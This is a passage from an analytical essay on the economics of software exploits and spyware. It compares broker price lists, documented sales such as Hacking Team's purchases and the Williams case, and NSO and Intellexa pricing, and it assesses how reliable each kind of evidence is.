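| Firefox, full chain | $300,000 | 23 |
| Microsoft Exchange (email server), running code | $250,000 | 28 |
| Windows, gaining more control once inside | $100,000 | 70 |
| Cisco, Fortinet, Citrix or SonicWall equipment | $100,000 | 70 |
| Home routers from D-Link, TP-Link or Netgear | $50,000 | 140 |

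The devices at the bottom are edge devices, the firewalls, routers and gateways that stand between an organisation's network and the internet. A compromised one can give an intruder a way into everything behind it. TrendAI argues that exploits for these devices are "significantly underpriced" for the access they provide, and that this explains why state-backed hackers like them so much. It says some campaigns have used one such exploit against hundreds of victims.

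The underpricing argument depends on why the price is low. If an exploit is worth far more to its buyers than they pay, then usefulness isn't setting the price, and a likely explanation is that many people can find these bugs and compete to sell them. That would make the low price a sign of an easy target. But cheap n-days may also hold the price down, however hard the zero-days are to find. TrendAI's own case study describes a flaw in Ivanti's remote-access product that Ivanti patched on 11 February 2025. A hacking group that analysts call UNC5221 began exploiting it in the middle of March, against customers who hadn't installed the patch. (Ivanti does appear on Crowdfense's list, but without a price.)

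TrendAI also compares Crowdfense's offers with prizes at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by its Zero Day Initiative, where entrants attack fully patched devices and the makers then get the details. It estimates that Crowdfense pays 20 to 40 times as much as the contest for a phone chain, but only 2 to 5 times as much for a home router exploit. The second range looks too narrow, because the contest paid $3,000 to $25,000 for router exploits and Crowdfense's $50,000 is 2 to about 17 times that. The premium for phones is still larger, but a phone entry in the contest doesn't have to work silently or without a click, so the two prices cover different amounts of work.

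Chrome and Firefox are more alike than phones and routers are, since they do nearly the same job on the same computers. Crowdfense offers five times as much for a full chain for desktop Chrome as for one for desktop Firefox. Chrome has many more users, so an exploit for it is worth more to a buyer, and Chrome may also be harder to break. The list alone doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each.

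Two brokers can also value the same targets very differently relative to each other. In September 2023, Operation Zero offered $20 million for a phone and $150,000 for Word, a ratio of about 133 to 1. Crowdfense's ratio was 14 to 1. Operation Zero offered nearly three times as much as Crowdfense for the phone but less than a third as much for Word. Hacking difficulty can't explain a ninefold difference between the ratios, because the targets were the same. The two firms had different customers with different needs, and perhaps different ideas about publicity. Their phone-to-firewall ratios were closer, at 100 to 1 for Operation Zero and 70 to 1 for Crowdfense. A ratio that is similar across brokers, as the firewall ratio roughly is, deserves more trust than any single price list.

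*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding bugs, describes public price lists as imperfect but good enough to show the order of magnitude of prices. This is true of the broad difference between phones and firewalls, but not of a single product such as the iPhone exploit chain, for which public offers in 2023 and 2024 ranged from $2 million to $20 million.

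### What an offer is worth as evidence

In April 2023 Mark Dowd, an exploit developer who helped build Azimuth, one of the firms that became Trenchant, used a slide at a security conference to stress that the prices on Zerodium's list were "up to" amounts. He explained the point later on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, where he also said he had asked the organisers not to publish the talk.

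Brokers attach strict conditions to their top prices. Zerodium said its payouts depended on the target's popularity and security, the versions and devices the exploit covered, how reliable it was, and whether the attacked program kept running afterwards. Crowdfense considers only fully functional, top-quality exploits and prices partial chains case by case. The advertised maximum is therefore the price of an ideal exploit, and most of what researchers bring to a broker falls short of that. According to the compilation, Dellago, Simpson and Woods found that brokers paid 30 to 70 percent of their advertised maximums. Like the 44 percent figure, this one is second-hand, but if it is right, a $7 million offer would mean an actual payment of between $2.1 million and $4.9 million.

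Brokers' budgets are another check on their advertised prices. In 2015, according to the compilation, Zerodium spent $400,000 to $600,000 a month, enough to buy about one iPhone exploit at its top price of $500,000 and nothing else. Crowdfense's 2019 programme had $15 million and a top price of $3 million, enough for five such purchases. Its 2024 programme had $30 million and a top price of $9 million, enough for three. Because the top price tripled while the budget only doubled, the increase is slightly weaker evidence that the firm expected to pay more.

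Offers are also advertisements. Operation Zero attributed its 2023 increase to high demand and, in the same thread, said it wanted to encourage developer teams to work with its platform. Press coverage of a $20 million offer costs the broker nothing and reaches researchers around the world, and the broker pays only if someone supplies an exploit that meets its conditions. Tsyrklevich (2015), a researcher who studied the leaked emails of the Italian spyware vendor Hacking Team, thought exploit markets allowed "unique quantitative comparisons" of how hard software is to attack. But he warned readers to be skeptical of price comparisons, since exploit developers gain from stating high prices and brokers sell poor exploits alongside good ones.

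Secrecy makes it easier for a broker to advertise millions and pay thousands without losing its suppliers, because sellers sign contracts they can't discuss. Sophia D'Antoine, founder of the security firm Margin Research, told the Atlantic Council that Zerodium could operate as it did because its government customers liked the lack of transparency.

IRIS C2, which says it sells hacking capabilities from McLean, Virginia, offers on its website to pay between $10,000 and $7 million for anything from a single component of an attack to a complete one, "depending on target, reliability, and operational value". Its X account, which dates from January 2025, had more than 4,000 followers by the summer of 2026.

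KrebsOnSecurity (2026) traced the website to a company called Calvexa Group, registered at an address occupied by the lobbyist Jack Burkman, whose longtime associate Jacob Wohl speaks for IRIS C2. The two men have set up fake intelligence companies to spread false claims about public figures, and in 2022 both pleaded guilty in Ohio to felony telecommunications fraud over a robocall campaign. Calvexa is a registered federal contractor, but a contracting database showed no direct government contracts. Wohl said in an interview that the firm had about 40 employees, none of whom could mention the job on LinkedIn, and that he couldn't discuss its government work. He has no formal training in computer security. The article doesn't document any exploit purchases by IRIS C2.

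The IRIS C2 offer looks normal on paper. Its bottom figure of $10,000 is the same as Crowdfense's, and its top figure matches Crowdfense's for an iPhone chain. That may be a coincidence, but anyone can publish a believable price list by copying the going rates, and the copy adds no new information. An analyst who added IRIS C2 to a chart of offers in 2026 would have seen a second buyer confirming Crowdfense's prices.

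A real broker's list can influence others too, so agreement between lists is weaker evidence than it looks. After Zerodium raised its offers in 2019, CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team for the EU's institutions, suggested that buyers without public lists might also be willing to pay more for rare and difficult vulnerabilities. That could well have been true already, or it could have become true because sellers could now quote Zerodium's higher offers when they negotiated.

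A cut in an offer is stronger evidence about the market than a rise, because raising a maximum offer costs a broker nothing unless someone claims it, while lowering one turns sellers away. Zerodium's 2019 cut for one-click iPhone attacks therefore probably reflected more supply than it wanted. But supply wasn't the only motive. The cut came days after Google's researchers had exposed a mass hack of iPhones through booby-trapped websites, and it helped put the firm's name in headlines about a flooded market.

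## What have buyers of exploits actually paid?

Actual payments are much harder to find than offers, because buyers and sellers usually agree to keep sales secret. Outsiders learn of a payment only when a court, a leak, an official or a participant reveals it, and some of these sources are more reliable than others.

Court records are the best evidence of what buyers have paid for exploits. A defendant who admits to receiving a certain sum gets into worse trouble if he lies, and investigators have usually traced the money. But prosecutors in national security cases don't want to explain what the exploits did, so a court can establish a price even when outsiders can't tell what was sold. Leaked contracts and emails are nearly as good and often describe the product better, though a price in an email may come from a deal that later collapsed. Officials sometimes announce what a government has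 spent, usually as a total with no list of purchases. Newspaper reports with named sources are a little less reliable, because readers depend on the sources' memory and motives.

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, an anonymous compilation, ranks the evidence in much the same order but doesn't always follow its own ranking. Its section for court-confirmed and government-disclosed sales includes a sale by Charlie Miller for which the only evidence is Miller's own paper, and the entry gets both the year and the software wrong. The section also includes the best-known leaked purchases, those of the spyware vendor Hacking Team. These entries are probably right, but they are second-hand because they come from Tsyrklevich's analysis of the company's emails.

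| Date | Exploit | Buyer | Paid | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Linux background program | US government organisation | $50,000 | Seller's own account |
| 2012 | iPhone | US government contractor | $250,000 | Press report, named broker |
| 2013 | Flash, non-exclusive | Hacking Team | $45,000 | Leaked emails |
| 2014 | Flash, non-exclusive | Hacking Team | $40,000 | Leaked emails |
| 2014 | Windows, gaining more control once inside, exclusive | Hacking Team | $95,000 | Leaked emails |
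| 2014–15 | Adobe Reader, exclusive | Hacking Team | $80,500 | Leaked emails |
| 2015 | Flash, non-exclusive | Hacking Team | $39,000 | Leaked emails |
| 2016 | iPhone 5C, passcode bypass | FBI | $900,000 | Press report |
| 2022–25 | Eight components, targets unknown | Operation Zero | $1.3M in total | Court case |

### One seller, two attempts

Miller found the Linux bug in one evening in the summer of 2005. It was in a daemon, a program that runs in the background, and an attacker could exploit it remotely. Miller had spent five years at the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a dispute with the agency over whether the bug was classified lasted until 27 July 2006, when he won. That day he offered the exploit to the government through a friend whose company had the right contacts and took a 10 percent cut.

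One organisation offered $10,000. Miller asked another for $80,000, and it agreed so quickly that he suspected he had asked for too little. The buyers required the exploit to work on a particular version of Linux, which it didn't yet do, so on 11 August he gave them the code to try to adapt. Two weeks later they still hadn't decided or paid him, and they had his exploit. He posted a hash of it (a short fingerprint of a file that doesn't reveal the contents) to a public mailing list, inside a fake message asking for another researcher's contact details, so that he could prove he'd had the exploit first if the buyers claimed the discovery. On 28 August he settled for $50,000, to be paid whether or not the exploit worked on that version, and he got the cheque in September.

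The two organisations' figures for the same code differed by a factor of eight, although the bug was just as hard to find. Miller thought his price might have been off by a factor of ten or more. The $50,000 paid for one evening's search by an unusually well-trained person, plus however long it took to write the exploit. Another hacker might have searched for months and found nothing.

Miller's second attempt to sell an exploit earned nothing. In January 2007 an acquaintance asked him to help sell a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint, which Miller guessed was worth $50,000 to a government or $20,000 to a company. Some offers were as low as $5,000, but one security company raised its offer from $8,000 to $12,000. Its staff wanted to speak to mutual acquaintances before buying. Miller was ready to send the exploit before receiving any money, even though the company was outside the United States and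 he would have had no recourse if it didn't pay. Then he learned that Microsoft had patched the flaw on 13 February, 24 days after his acquaintance found it.

A table of prices leaves out failed sales like this, so it makes the trade look better paid than it is. Adriel Desautels, who brokered exploits through a group called SNOSoft, told Miller that it closed one or two high-quality deals a month out of about five submissions a day, or roughly one in a hundred. Desautels valued a significant, reliable exploit at $125,000. According to the compiler, sales through his firm Netragard averaged $17,000 to $18,000, about 14 percent of that, and the largest was $200,000. The valuation and the average can both be accurate if most of the exploits Netragard sold weren't significant and reliable.

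### What Hacking Team paid

Hacking Team bought several exploits from outsiders to get its spyware onto computers. Its three purchases of exploits for Flash, a browser plug-in for video and animation that was notorious for its security bugs, were all from one researcher, Vitaliy Toropov, on non-exclusive terms. They are the closest thing on record to a repeated sale of one product, and the price fell from $45,000 in 2013 to $39,000 in 2015. The fall could reflect a discount for a regular customer or a plentiful supply of Flash exploits, and it is too small to show which. Brokers' offers for iPhone exploits were rising steeply over roughly the same period, so prices for the two targets at least moved in different directions.

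Hacking Team also bargained sellers down. Netragard listed the Adobe Reader exploit at $100,000 and accepted $80,500, or 81 percent of its asking price. Another broker, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, asked $150,000 for the Windows exploit and accepted $95,000, or 63 percent. These are discounts on sellers' asking prices, so they don't show how far a broker's payments fall below the maximum it advertises.

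Hacking Team paid at least as much for its Reader and Windows exploits as the first public maximums, which appeared on Zerodium's launch list of November 2015. Zerodium offered up to $80,000 for Adobe Reader, almost exactly what Hacking Team had paid, and up to $50,000 for the kind of Windows exploit that had cost Hacking Team $95,000. This is probably because Hacking Team bought those two from brokers, while Zerodium's list was for researchers selling to a broker. For Flash, Zerodium offered up to $80,000, about twice what Toropov received, but it wanted an exploit that also escaped the sandbox, and Toropov remained free to sell his to others. Exploits cost more through a middleman than at the source, so an exploit's "market price" depends on whether it refers to what the middleman paid or what the middleman charged.

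The compiler also lists a pair of exploits from Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, one for Reader and one for the Windows kernel, at about $200,000 together. Hacking Team paid $175,500 in total for the Reader and Windows exploits it bought separately. So a short chain cost roughly as much as its components, at least for one buyer around 2014. If that held generally, outsiders could estimate the price of a chain from the prices of its components, but one example is weak evidence, and exploits from different sellers may not work together.

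### Two iPhone sales

When Andy Greenberg published his Forbes price chart in 2012, he also reported that a broker known as the grugq had sold an iPhone exploit to a US government contractor for $250,000. The chart's top price for an iPhone exploit was also $250,000, so the sale and the estimate may not be independent evidence.

The second sale followed a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI couldn't get past the passcode on a gunman's iPhone 5C and asked a court to make Apple help, but dropped the case in March 2016 after an outside party found a way in. In 2021 the Washington Post identified that party as Azimuth, the Australian firm that had since become part of Trenchant. The compiler gives the price as $900,000 and rates the evidence as medium to high.

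The price of an iPhone exploit rose 3.6-fold between these two sales, or about 38 percent a year, which is close to the growth in brokers' offers. The match probably means little. Azimuth's chain, called Condor, was for police who had the phone in their hands, so it didn't have to reach a stranger's phone over the internet unnoticed. It began with a flaw in code from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that Apple used for accessories plugged into the phone's port. Zerodium's $1.5 million offer six months later was for a remote attack. The FBI was also in a hurry because of a public court fight, so it may have paid more than other buyers would have for a way into an older phone.

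### Eight components for $1.3 million

In the best-documented sale, Peter Williams, the Trenchant executive, opened an email account under the name "John Taylor" in April 2022 and agreed to sell a Russian broker one exploit for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency, as Zero Day reported. He kept stealing and selling exploits until August 2025, even after the FBI had interviewed him about the theft. The journalist Kim Zetter identified the broker as Operation Zero in late 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Defense Contractor Employee Jailed for Selling 8 Zero-Days to Russian Broker* (2026). Prosecutors said that Williams had signed contracts worth up to $4 million and received $1.3 million for the exploits he delivered, which the Department of Justice described as at least eight components.

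Divided by eight, $1.3 million is $162,500 each. Operation Zero publicly offered up to $20 million for a phone exploit, so it seems to have paid about 0.8 percent of its advertised maximum. The compiler cites the case to support a rule that brokers pay 30 to 70 percent of their maximums, but 0.8 percent is far below that range.

The 0.8 percent isn't a discount rate, though, mainly because the goods were stolen. Stolen cars sell cheaply too, so their prices are a poor guide to what cars cost to build. Trenchant had already paid for the research, so Williams could profit at almost any price that made up for the risk of prison. He couldn't easily shop around, since a Western buyer might have recognised the code or reported him. He also earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant in the same years, so he didn't need the money to live on.

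He may also have sold parts of attacks, which would not have earned the top price. Prosecutors call the goods "components", while Treasury officials, quoted in MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*, call them "proprietary cyber tools". Nobody has said publicly which products the tools targeted. The $240,000 contract would fall near the bottom of Operation Zero's range of $200,000 to $20 million, although it predates that offer by 17 months.

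Williams had collected about a third of the $4 million when the scheme ended, because part of it was to come later as support payments. If the contracts had run to completion, he would have received up to $500,000 per component. The deals also varied widely in size, which an average hides. The compiler lists one contract from December 2023 worth $2 million, half the total, but it isn't clear how many components it covered.

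The court case produced several other values for the same goods:

| Measure | Total | Average per component |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to Williams | $1.3M | $162,500 |
| Promised in his contracts | Up to $4M | Up to $500,000 |
| Restitution ordered | $11.3M | $1.4M |
| Loss to the employer that Williams admitted | $35M | $4.4M |

The $35 million figure is weaker evidence of the tools' value than it looks. Zero Day reports that Williams told FBI agents he believed two of the eight tools alone were worth about that much, and prosecutors used his estimate when they asked for $35 million in restitution. Trenchant and its parent company gave the court sealed evidence of their losses. In May 2026 the judge ordered Williams to pay them $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million.

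If Williams was right about those two tools, they were worth $17.5 million each, close to Operation Zero's $20 million. But he was estimating what Trenchant could have earned from all its customers, which include intelligence agencies in five allied countries, not what one Russian broker paid for a copy. The admitted loss was 27 times the payment, and neither figure is the production cost.

The Treasury alleges that Operation Zero, the buyer, resold the stolen tools and also tried to sell exploits to foreign intelligence agencies, according to The Hacker News. These claims come from a sanctions announcement and no court has tested them, so they are weaker evidence than Williams's guilty plea. The Treasury and the State Department announced the sanctions on 24 February 2026, the day a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. Baker McKenzie notes that the sanctions were the first under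 the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law against the theft of trade secrets. Williams's contracts predate the sanctions, so his prices include no premium for the risk of violating them.

### What the headline sum leaves out

Buyers of exploits often pay in instalments, which stop if the software's maker patches the flaw. Hacking Team agreed to pay $45,000 for the first Flash exploit it bought from Toropov, with half due at the start and a quarter in each of the next two months, so only $22,500 was guaranteed. If the chance of a patch is 10 percent each month, the seller will collect an average of $22,500 + 0.9 × $11,250 + 0.81 × $11,250, or about $41,700. At 30 percent, the average falls to about $35,900 for the same $45,000 contract.

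Instalments therefore move some of the risk from the buyer to the seller. A seller who expects faster patching can ask for a higher headline price or for more of the money up front, but headline prices don't show how much is paid up front. Toropov's third sale paid 60 percent up front instead of 50, although his reasons for agreeing to that aren't known.

Maintenance has the opposite effect, since part of the price pays for work the seller does after the sale. Hacking Team also bought expertise by the year, through a consulting agreement worth about $60,000 with Qavar Security, a Singapore company. That sum can't be converted into a price per exploit without knowing how many exploits the consultant supplied.

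We can't tell from Hacking Team's purchases how much extra exclusive rights cost, because it bought Flash exploits without them and Reader and Windows exploits with them. Miller suggested enforcing exclusivity with a clause that would make a researcher return the money if she revealed the bug, but a buyer would have trouble proving that she had resold it privately. He thought his NSA contacts had helped his own sale because they gave the buyer some confidence that he wouldn't sell the exploit twice.

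The broker also takes a share. According to the compiler, the former exploit broker Maor Shwartz told the Black Hat security conference in 2019 that his commission was 17 percent from companies and 15 percent from governments. The compiler gives the grugq's rate as about 15 percent. On the $250,000 iPhone sale, 15 percent was $37,500, which left the developer $212,500.

Commissions of this size can't explain the former White House official's claim that customers pay seven to ten times what an uninformed researcher received. Twelve middlemen in a row would each have to take 15 percent to multiply the price by seven. A much simpler explanation is that a broker buys an exploit outright from someone who doesn't know its value, then resells it for whatever a government will pay, perhaps to several governments. The markup depends on how little the researcher knows about the exploit's value, and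 the government's price may be very far from what the work cost.

### How governments buy

Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 included a budget line of $25.1 million for the NSA's "covert purchases of software vulnerabilities" that year. This is good evidence of what the agency planned to spend but very poor evidence of prices, because the number of purchases is missing. The compiler estimates that the money bought 100 to 600 exploits, but this assumes prices of $40,000 to $250,000, so the estimate can't be used to check those prices.

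Subscriptions also make it harder to tell what a single exploit cost. The NSA bought a twelve-month subscription from Vupen in 2012, but the government blacked out the price before releasing the contract. Around the same time, boutique firms were selling packages of about 25 zero-days a year for $2.5 million, or $100,000 each. The NSA's $25.1 million would have paid for ten such packages, but the $100,000 didn't buy exclusive use of a zero-day, because a firm could sell the same 25 to other subscribers.

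The Atlantic Council's 2025 interviews suggest that American prices reflect more than the difficulty of the hack. DeSombre Bernsen found that US agencies favour large prime contractors, which hold the main contract and hire other firms for parts of the work. Agencies also demand very high levels of accuracy, stealth and trust, which push them towards expensive zero-days. An exploit that is good enough for another buyer might not meet these standards, so American prices partly cover extra testing and a trusted supplier. Middlemen with government connections raise the cost and reduce trust between buyers and sellers. To simplify purchases, DeSombre Bernsen recommends a government-sponsored broker inside a federally funded research centre.

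In her account, China buys exploits differently. Its agencies award contracts through many separate offices, keep the contracts short and hire companies to carry out whole operations. They also get more use out of an exploit by continuing to work with it after it becomes an n-day. Both countries increasingly depend on private suppliers because their agencies need more exploits but produce fewer themselves.

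Leaked files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, contain some prices for this outsourced work. According to the compiler of these prices, breaking into an email inbox cost $10,000 to $75,000, and a contract to hack Vietnam's economy ministry cost $55,000. These prices are for access, and i-Soon probably used well-known techniques for much of the work. The ministry contract cost less than Hacking Team had paid ten years earlier for one Windows exploit that works only if the attacker already has access to the computer.

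## What do spyware vendors' prices and budgets add?

i-Soon's customers paid for the contents of a mailbox, however the company got in, and the customers of spyware vendors pay for access in much the same way. But a vendor also has to pay its own staff, year after year, to find new ways into the same phones, and this spending is close to a production cost. Most of the evidence about vendors' prices and spending comes from NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus, which released very little of it willingly.

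### What NSO charged

NSO's best-known price list comes from internal documents that two people who had dealt with the company gave to the New York Times. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reprinted the Times report in September 2016. One commercial proposal charged a flat installation fee plus an amount based on the number and type of phones.

| Item | Price | Price per phone |
|---|---|---|
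| Installation | $500,000 | – |
| 10 iPhones | $650,000 | $65,000 |
| 10 Android phones | $650,000 | $65,000 |
| 5 BlackBerrys | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| 5 Symbian phones | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| 10 extra targets | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| 20 extra targets | $250,000 | $12,500 |
| 50 extra targets | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 extra targets | $800,000 | $8,000 |
| Maintenance, each later year | 17% of the total | – |

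A government that wanted to watch ten iPhones would have paid $1.15 million up front and $195,500 each year after that. Adding 100 targets would have raised the up-front price to $1.95 million but lowered it per phone from $115,000 to about $17,700.

These prices are hard to square with difficulty. iPhones and Android phones cost the same, although Zerodium's first list, in November 2015, offered five times as much for an iPhone exploit as for an Android one. A BlackBerry cost more than either. It probably wasn't harder to break, and a likelier reason is that fewer governments asked for BlackBerrys, so each of them had to cover more of NSO's work. (*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* gives ten BlackBerrys for the same $500,000, which would make them cheaper than iPhones, but the New York Times had the documents.)

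Later prices, from 2018 to 2020, came out in court after WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, sued NSO over a 2019 attack that used the app's calling system to infect phones. NSO's executives had to testify, and Meta published transcripts of the recorded testimony shown at the 2025 damages trial. In Meta's *Designation List Report* (2025), Sarit Bizinsky Gil, NSO's vice president of global business operations, recalled a standard price in Europe of around $7 million for 15 "concurrent targets" with one-click attacks only. Zero-click attacks, which NSO called "covert", cost perhaps $1 million or $1.5 million more, and the right to use Pegasus outside the customer's own country could add $1 million to $2 million. She was speaking from memory and accepted that some customers might have paid more than $7 million.

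"Concurrent" means that the customer could watch 15 phones at a time, or about $467,000 per simultaneous target. The price per phone depends on how often the customer switches targets. Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026), an analysis of documents from the same lawsuit, found that licences also capped the number of different targets, but Gil's testimony doesn't include those caps.

The older proposal would have charged between $1.15 million and $1.3 million for 15 phones, so the European price was five or six times higher. That difference may not reflect how much harder phones had become to hack. The proposal may be much older than the newspaper report, since it still had a price for Symbian, a phone system popular in the 2000s, and it may have counted targets differently. NSO also had little competition by then, and a seller in that position can charge as much as its customers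 are willing to pay. Its chief executive, Yaron Shohat, testified that he knew of no competitor in 2018 and 2019 that could infect a broad range of Android phones without a click, according to Meta's transcript.

The add-on prices are more useful because one company set both in the same period. Making an attack work without a click is a serious technical problem, and NSO charged $1 million to $1.5 million for it. Gil called it an "upsell" to customers who had signed up before the company had any zero-click methods. Letting a customer infect phones abroad is mostly a matter of permission. According to Amnesty International, Pegasus checks the target's country code and current location against the licence before it infects a phone, and the ban on targets in countries such as the United States is a policy rather than a technical limit. Yet this permission cost as much as the zero-click upgrade,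 or slightly more. Both prices seem to reflect what the feature was worth to the customer.

Part of the $7 million covered services other than exploits. NSO's staff surveyed the customer's server room, checked its cooling and power supply, and installed the machines. A department called White Services bought anonymous servers and set up new accounts for each customer so that nobody could trace the attacks, and a support centre watched for security alerts around the clock.

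### What governments paid and vendors offered

The amounts governments have paid vary even more than the prices on NSO's lists. The figures below come from *Confirmed Historical Prices*, except for the American agencies' payments, which The Jerusalem Post took from court records.

| Customer or offer | Date | Vendor | Sum | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico's Attorney General's Office | 2014 | NSO | $32M | Press report |
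| Mexico, 31 contracts | 2011–18 | NSO | $61M in total | Government statement |
| Ghana | 2015 | NSO, through a reseller | $8M, of which $5.5M went to NSO | Press report on a criminal case |
| Saudi Arabia | 2017 | NSO | $55M | Press report, anonymous sources |
| CIA and FBI together | Not given | NSO | $7.6M | Court records |
| Offer, 10 phones at a time, unlimited infections | Leaked 2023 | Intellexa | €16M | Leaked document |
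| Offer | 2022 | Intellexa | €13.6M | Leaked document |
| Offer | Leaked 2021 | Candiru | €16M | Leaked document |

If the reports are right, NSO received ten times as much from Saudi Arabia as from the Ghana deal two years earlier. The Saudis probably bought a larger licence and could afford to pay more, and NSO didn't need exploits ten times as difficult for them. The size of neither licence is public. In Ghana the reseller added 45 percent to NSO's price, and three former officials later went to prison over the deal, so its $8 million price is a poor guide to anything technical. Mexico's 31 contracts averaged about $2 million each, but if the $32 million contract was one of them, the other thirty averaged less than $1 million. India reportedly got Pegasus as part of a weapons and intelligence package worth about $2 billion, so the price of Pegasus alone can't be worked out.

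Intellexa, which sells Predator, itemised some of its charges in the leaked offers. The compiler lists €3 million for persistence, €1.2 million for the right to target phones in five more countries, and about €9,000 per successful infection. The €9,000 is probably the charge for each extra infection rather than an average, because a €13.6 million system would need about 1,500 infections to average €9,000 each.

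Persistence's value to the customer explains its €3 million price fairly well, even though it seems a purely technical feature and costs more than the permission for extra countries. Without persistence, the operator has to infect a phone again each time it restarts. If each new infection costs €9,000, €3 million pays for 333 of them, which ten phones restarting once a week would use up in about eight months. A customer with unlimited infections would save nothing, and would be paying for convenience and fewer chances of getting caught. The €3 million may therefore be an estimate of what customers would otherwise spend or risk, and the cost of building persistence may be higher or lower.

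i-Soon's prices have a different basis. *What Is a Bug Worth?* attributes the range of $10,000 to $75,000 per mailbox to the American indictment of March 2025, though other accounts attribute it to the 2024 leak of i-Soon's files. i-Soon worked for 43 provincial and municipal security bureaus and probably had to break into many of the mailboxes one at a time, by tricking their owners or guessing passwords.

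NSO's older proposal charged $8,000 to $15,000 for each extra phone, so access to everything on one more iPhone cost about as much as the cheapest of i-Soon's mailboxes. NSO could charge so little because it had already paid for a way into every phone of that type. The similar prices therefore don't show that an iPhone is as easy to break into as an email account.

### One chain, many customers

Accountants call this spreading of a fixed cost amortisation. Suppose a vendor spends $6 million on a full chain for the iPhone. Apple's updates keep breaking the chain, so the vendor spends another $200,000 a month on repairs, a figure that *What Is a Bug Worth?* uses as an illustration. After 20 months Apple closes the chain for good, by which time it has cost the vendor $10 million in total.

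If one agency had built the chain for itself and used it on 20 phones, each phone would have cost $500,000. The vendor has 20 government customers that each infect 50 phones, so the same chain costs $10,000 per phone. The table shows the effect of tripling the chain's cost.

| Illustrative case | Cost of chain | Customers | Phones per customer | Cost per customer | Cost per phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
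| Agency working alone | $10M | 1 | 20 | $10M | $500,000 |
| Vendor | $10M | 20 | 50 | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Vendor, harder target | $30M | 20 | 50 | $1.5M | $30,000 |
| Vendor, harder target and more customers | $30M | 60 | 50 | $500,000 | $10,000 |

In the last row, the iPhone has become three times as expensive to break, but the cost per customer and the cost per phone have not changed. An outsider who watched only the vendor's prices would conclude that nothing had happened. Prices could also rise without any improvement in Apple's security. If the vendor lost half its customers to sanctions, it would have to recover the same cost from the rest and might double its prices.

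Actual vendors come fairly close to this picture. Hacking Team's 70 government clients paid it about $44 million between 2003 and 2015. The five exploit purchases whose individual prices are known cost it $299,500, or 0.7 percent of that revenue. This leaves out the cost of its own researchers and any purchases that nobody has found in the leak, so the true share was higher. But in early 2012 Egypt alone paid about $73,000 for access to the company's "exploit portal", more than Hacking Team later paid for any of its three Flash exploits.

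The numbers of NSO's customers and hacked phones are uncertain. The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses* reports, from a court filing based on a damages expert's testimony, that NSO charged up to $6.8 million for a one-year licence to its WhatsApp methods and took in at least $31 million in 2019. If all of that came from those licences, at least five customers bought one. NSO's head of research, Tamir Gazneli, testified that the company broke into thousands of devices between 2018 and 2020. Davis Polk, the law firm that represented Meta, gives "up to tens of thousands" of people for WhatsApp alone.

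Those counts are so far apart that any cost per phone is nearly meaningless. If NSO spent $50 million a year on research for those three years, it spent $30,000 per phone for 5,000 phones or $5,000 per phone for 30,000. Apple and Google could have made phones six times harder to break into without moving the cost per phone outside that range.

### The cost of keeping a way in

A vendor can't spread its costs so easily if its methods keep failing, and the WhatsApp case provides unusually good evidence of how that happens. In an internal announcement on 25 January 2018, NSO approved a new version of Pegasus that introduced Heaven, a zero-click method that worked through WhatsApp on a broad range of Android phones. That December, an NSO support employee warned colleagues that WhatsApp had changed its servers, that every installation was failing, and that crashes might expose the method. NSO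 called one or more of its WhatsApp methods Hummingbird. According to Meta's transcript, Ramon Eshkar, a senior vice president at NSO, agreed that in at least one such case the company's researchers got Hummingbird working again.

It failed again in May 2019, after WhatsApp released a new version. Eshkar wrote to colleagues that "these kind of capabilities comes and go". They had to withdraw the method from customers because any further attempt would fail and leave a trace. They then had to work out which expected sales were at risk while the company prepared its "next solution". Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, reported from the court filings that one version of the company's WhatsApp attack was still active in May 2020, after WhatsApp had sued.

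Two failures in five months is a much higher rate than the RAND study's average exploit life of 6.9 years would suggest. But RAND studied a private stockpile, and heavy use makes discovery more likely. NSO's customers targeted 1,400 WhatsApp users in the 2019 attacks alone.

Closing a method can be cheap once the defender knows about it. The jury awarded Meta the full cost of its employees' response to the May 2019 attacks, according to Davis Polk, and that cost was $444,719. This is about a fifteenth of the most that NSO charged one customer for a year's use of the WhatsApp methods. It doesn't include what Meta spends on security in ordinary years, without which it might never have noticed the attack. (The jury also awarded $167 million in punitive damages, which the judge later cut to $4 million. Those sums were punishment and don't measure anyone's costs.)

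According to Meta's *Winning the Fight Against Spyware Merchant NSO* (2025), NSO admitted at trial that it spends tens of millions of dollars a year developing ways to install its spyware through messaging apps, browsers and operating systems. Dividing a vendor's research spending for a year by the average number of infection methods that worked during that year gives the cost of keeping one method working for a year. A vendor that spends $50 million and keeps five methods working pays $10 million for each. If phone makers then block methods faster, and the vendor has to spend $75 million to keep five working, the cost rises to $15 million each, regardless of what the vendor charges its customers.

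This spending may measure difficulty better than any price list, mainly because it is a cost. It includes the failed attempts, which no sale price shows directly, and the repairs. It doesn't depend on how badly a government wanted a phone or how many other governments shared the bill. The vendor is also free to look for the cheapest method that works, which brings its spending close to Schechter's "cost to break", the expected cost to the most efficient attacker. Shohat testified that customers "don't care which vector they use" as long as they get the intelligence, and Pegasus never let them choose among its zero-click methods.

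Research spending is also an imperfect measure of how hard hacking is. A vendor that has just signed several large contracts may hire more researchers because it can afford them, which raises its cost per method even though phones are no harder to break. Some of the spending goes toward spare methods that the vendor holds back until a current one fails, and leaving these out of the count makes each method in use look too expensive. A vendor that buys exploits from outside pays market prices for them, so its budget also reflects the distortions of the exploit market.

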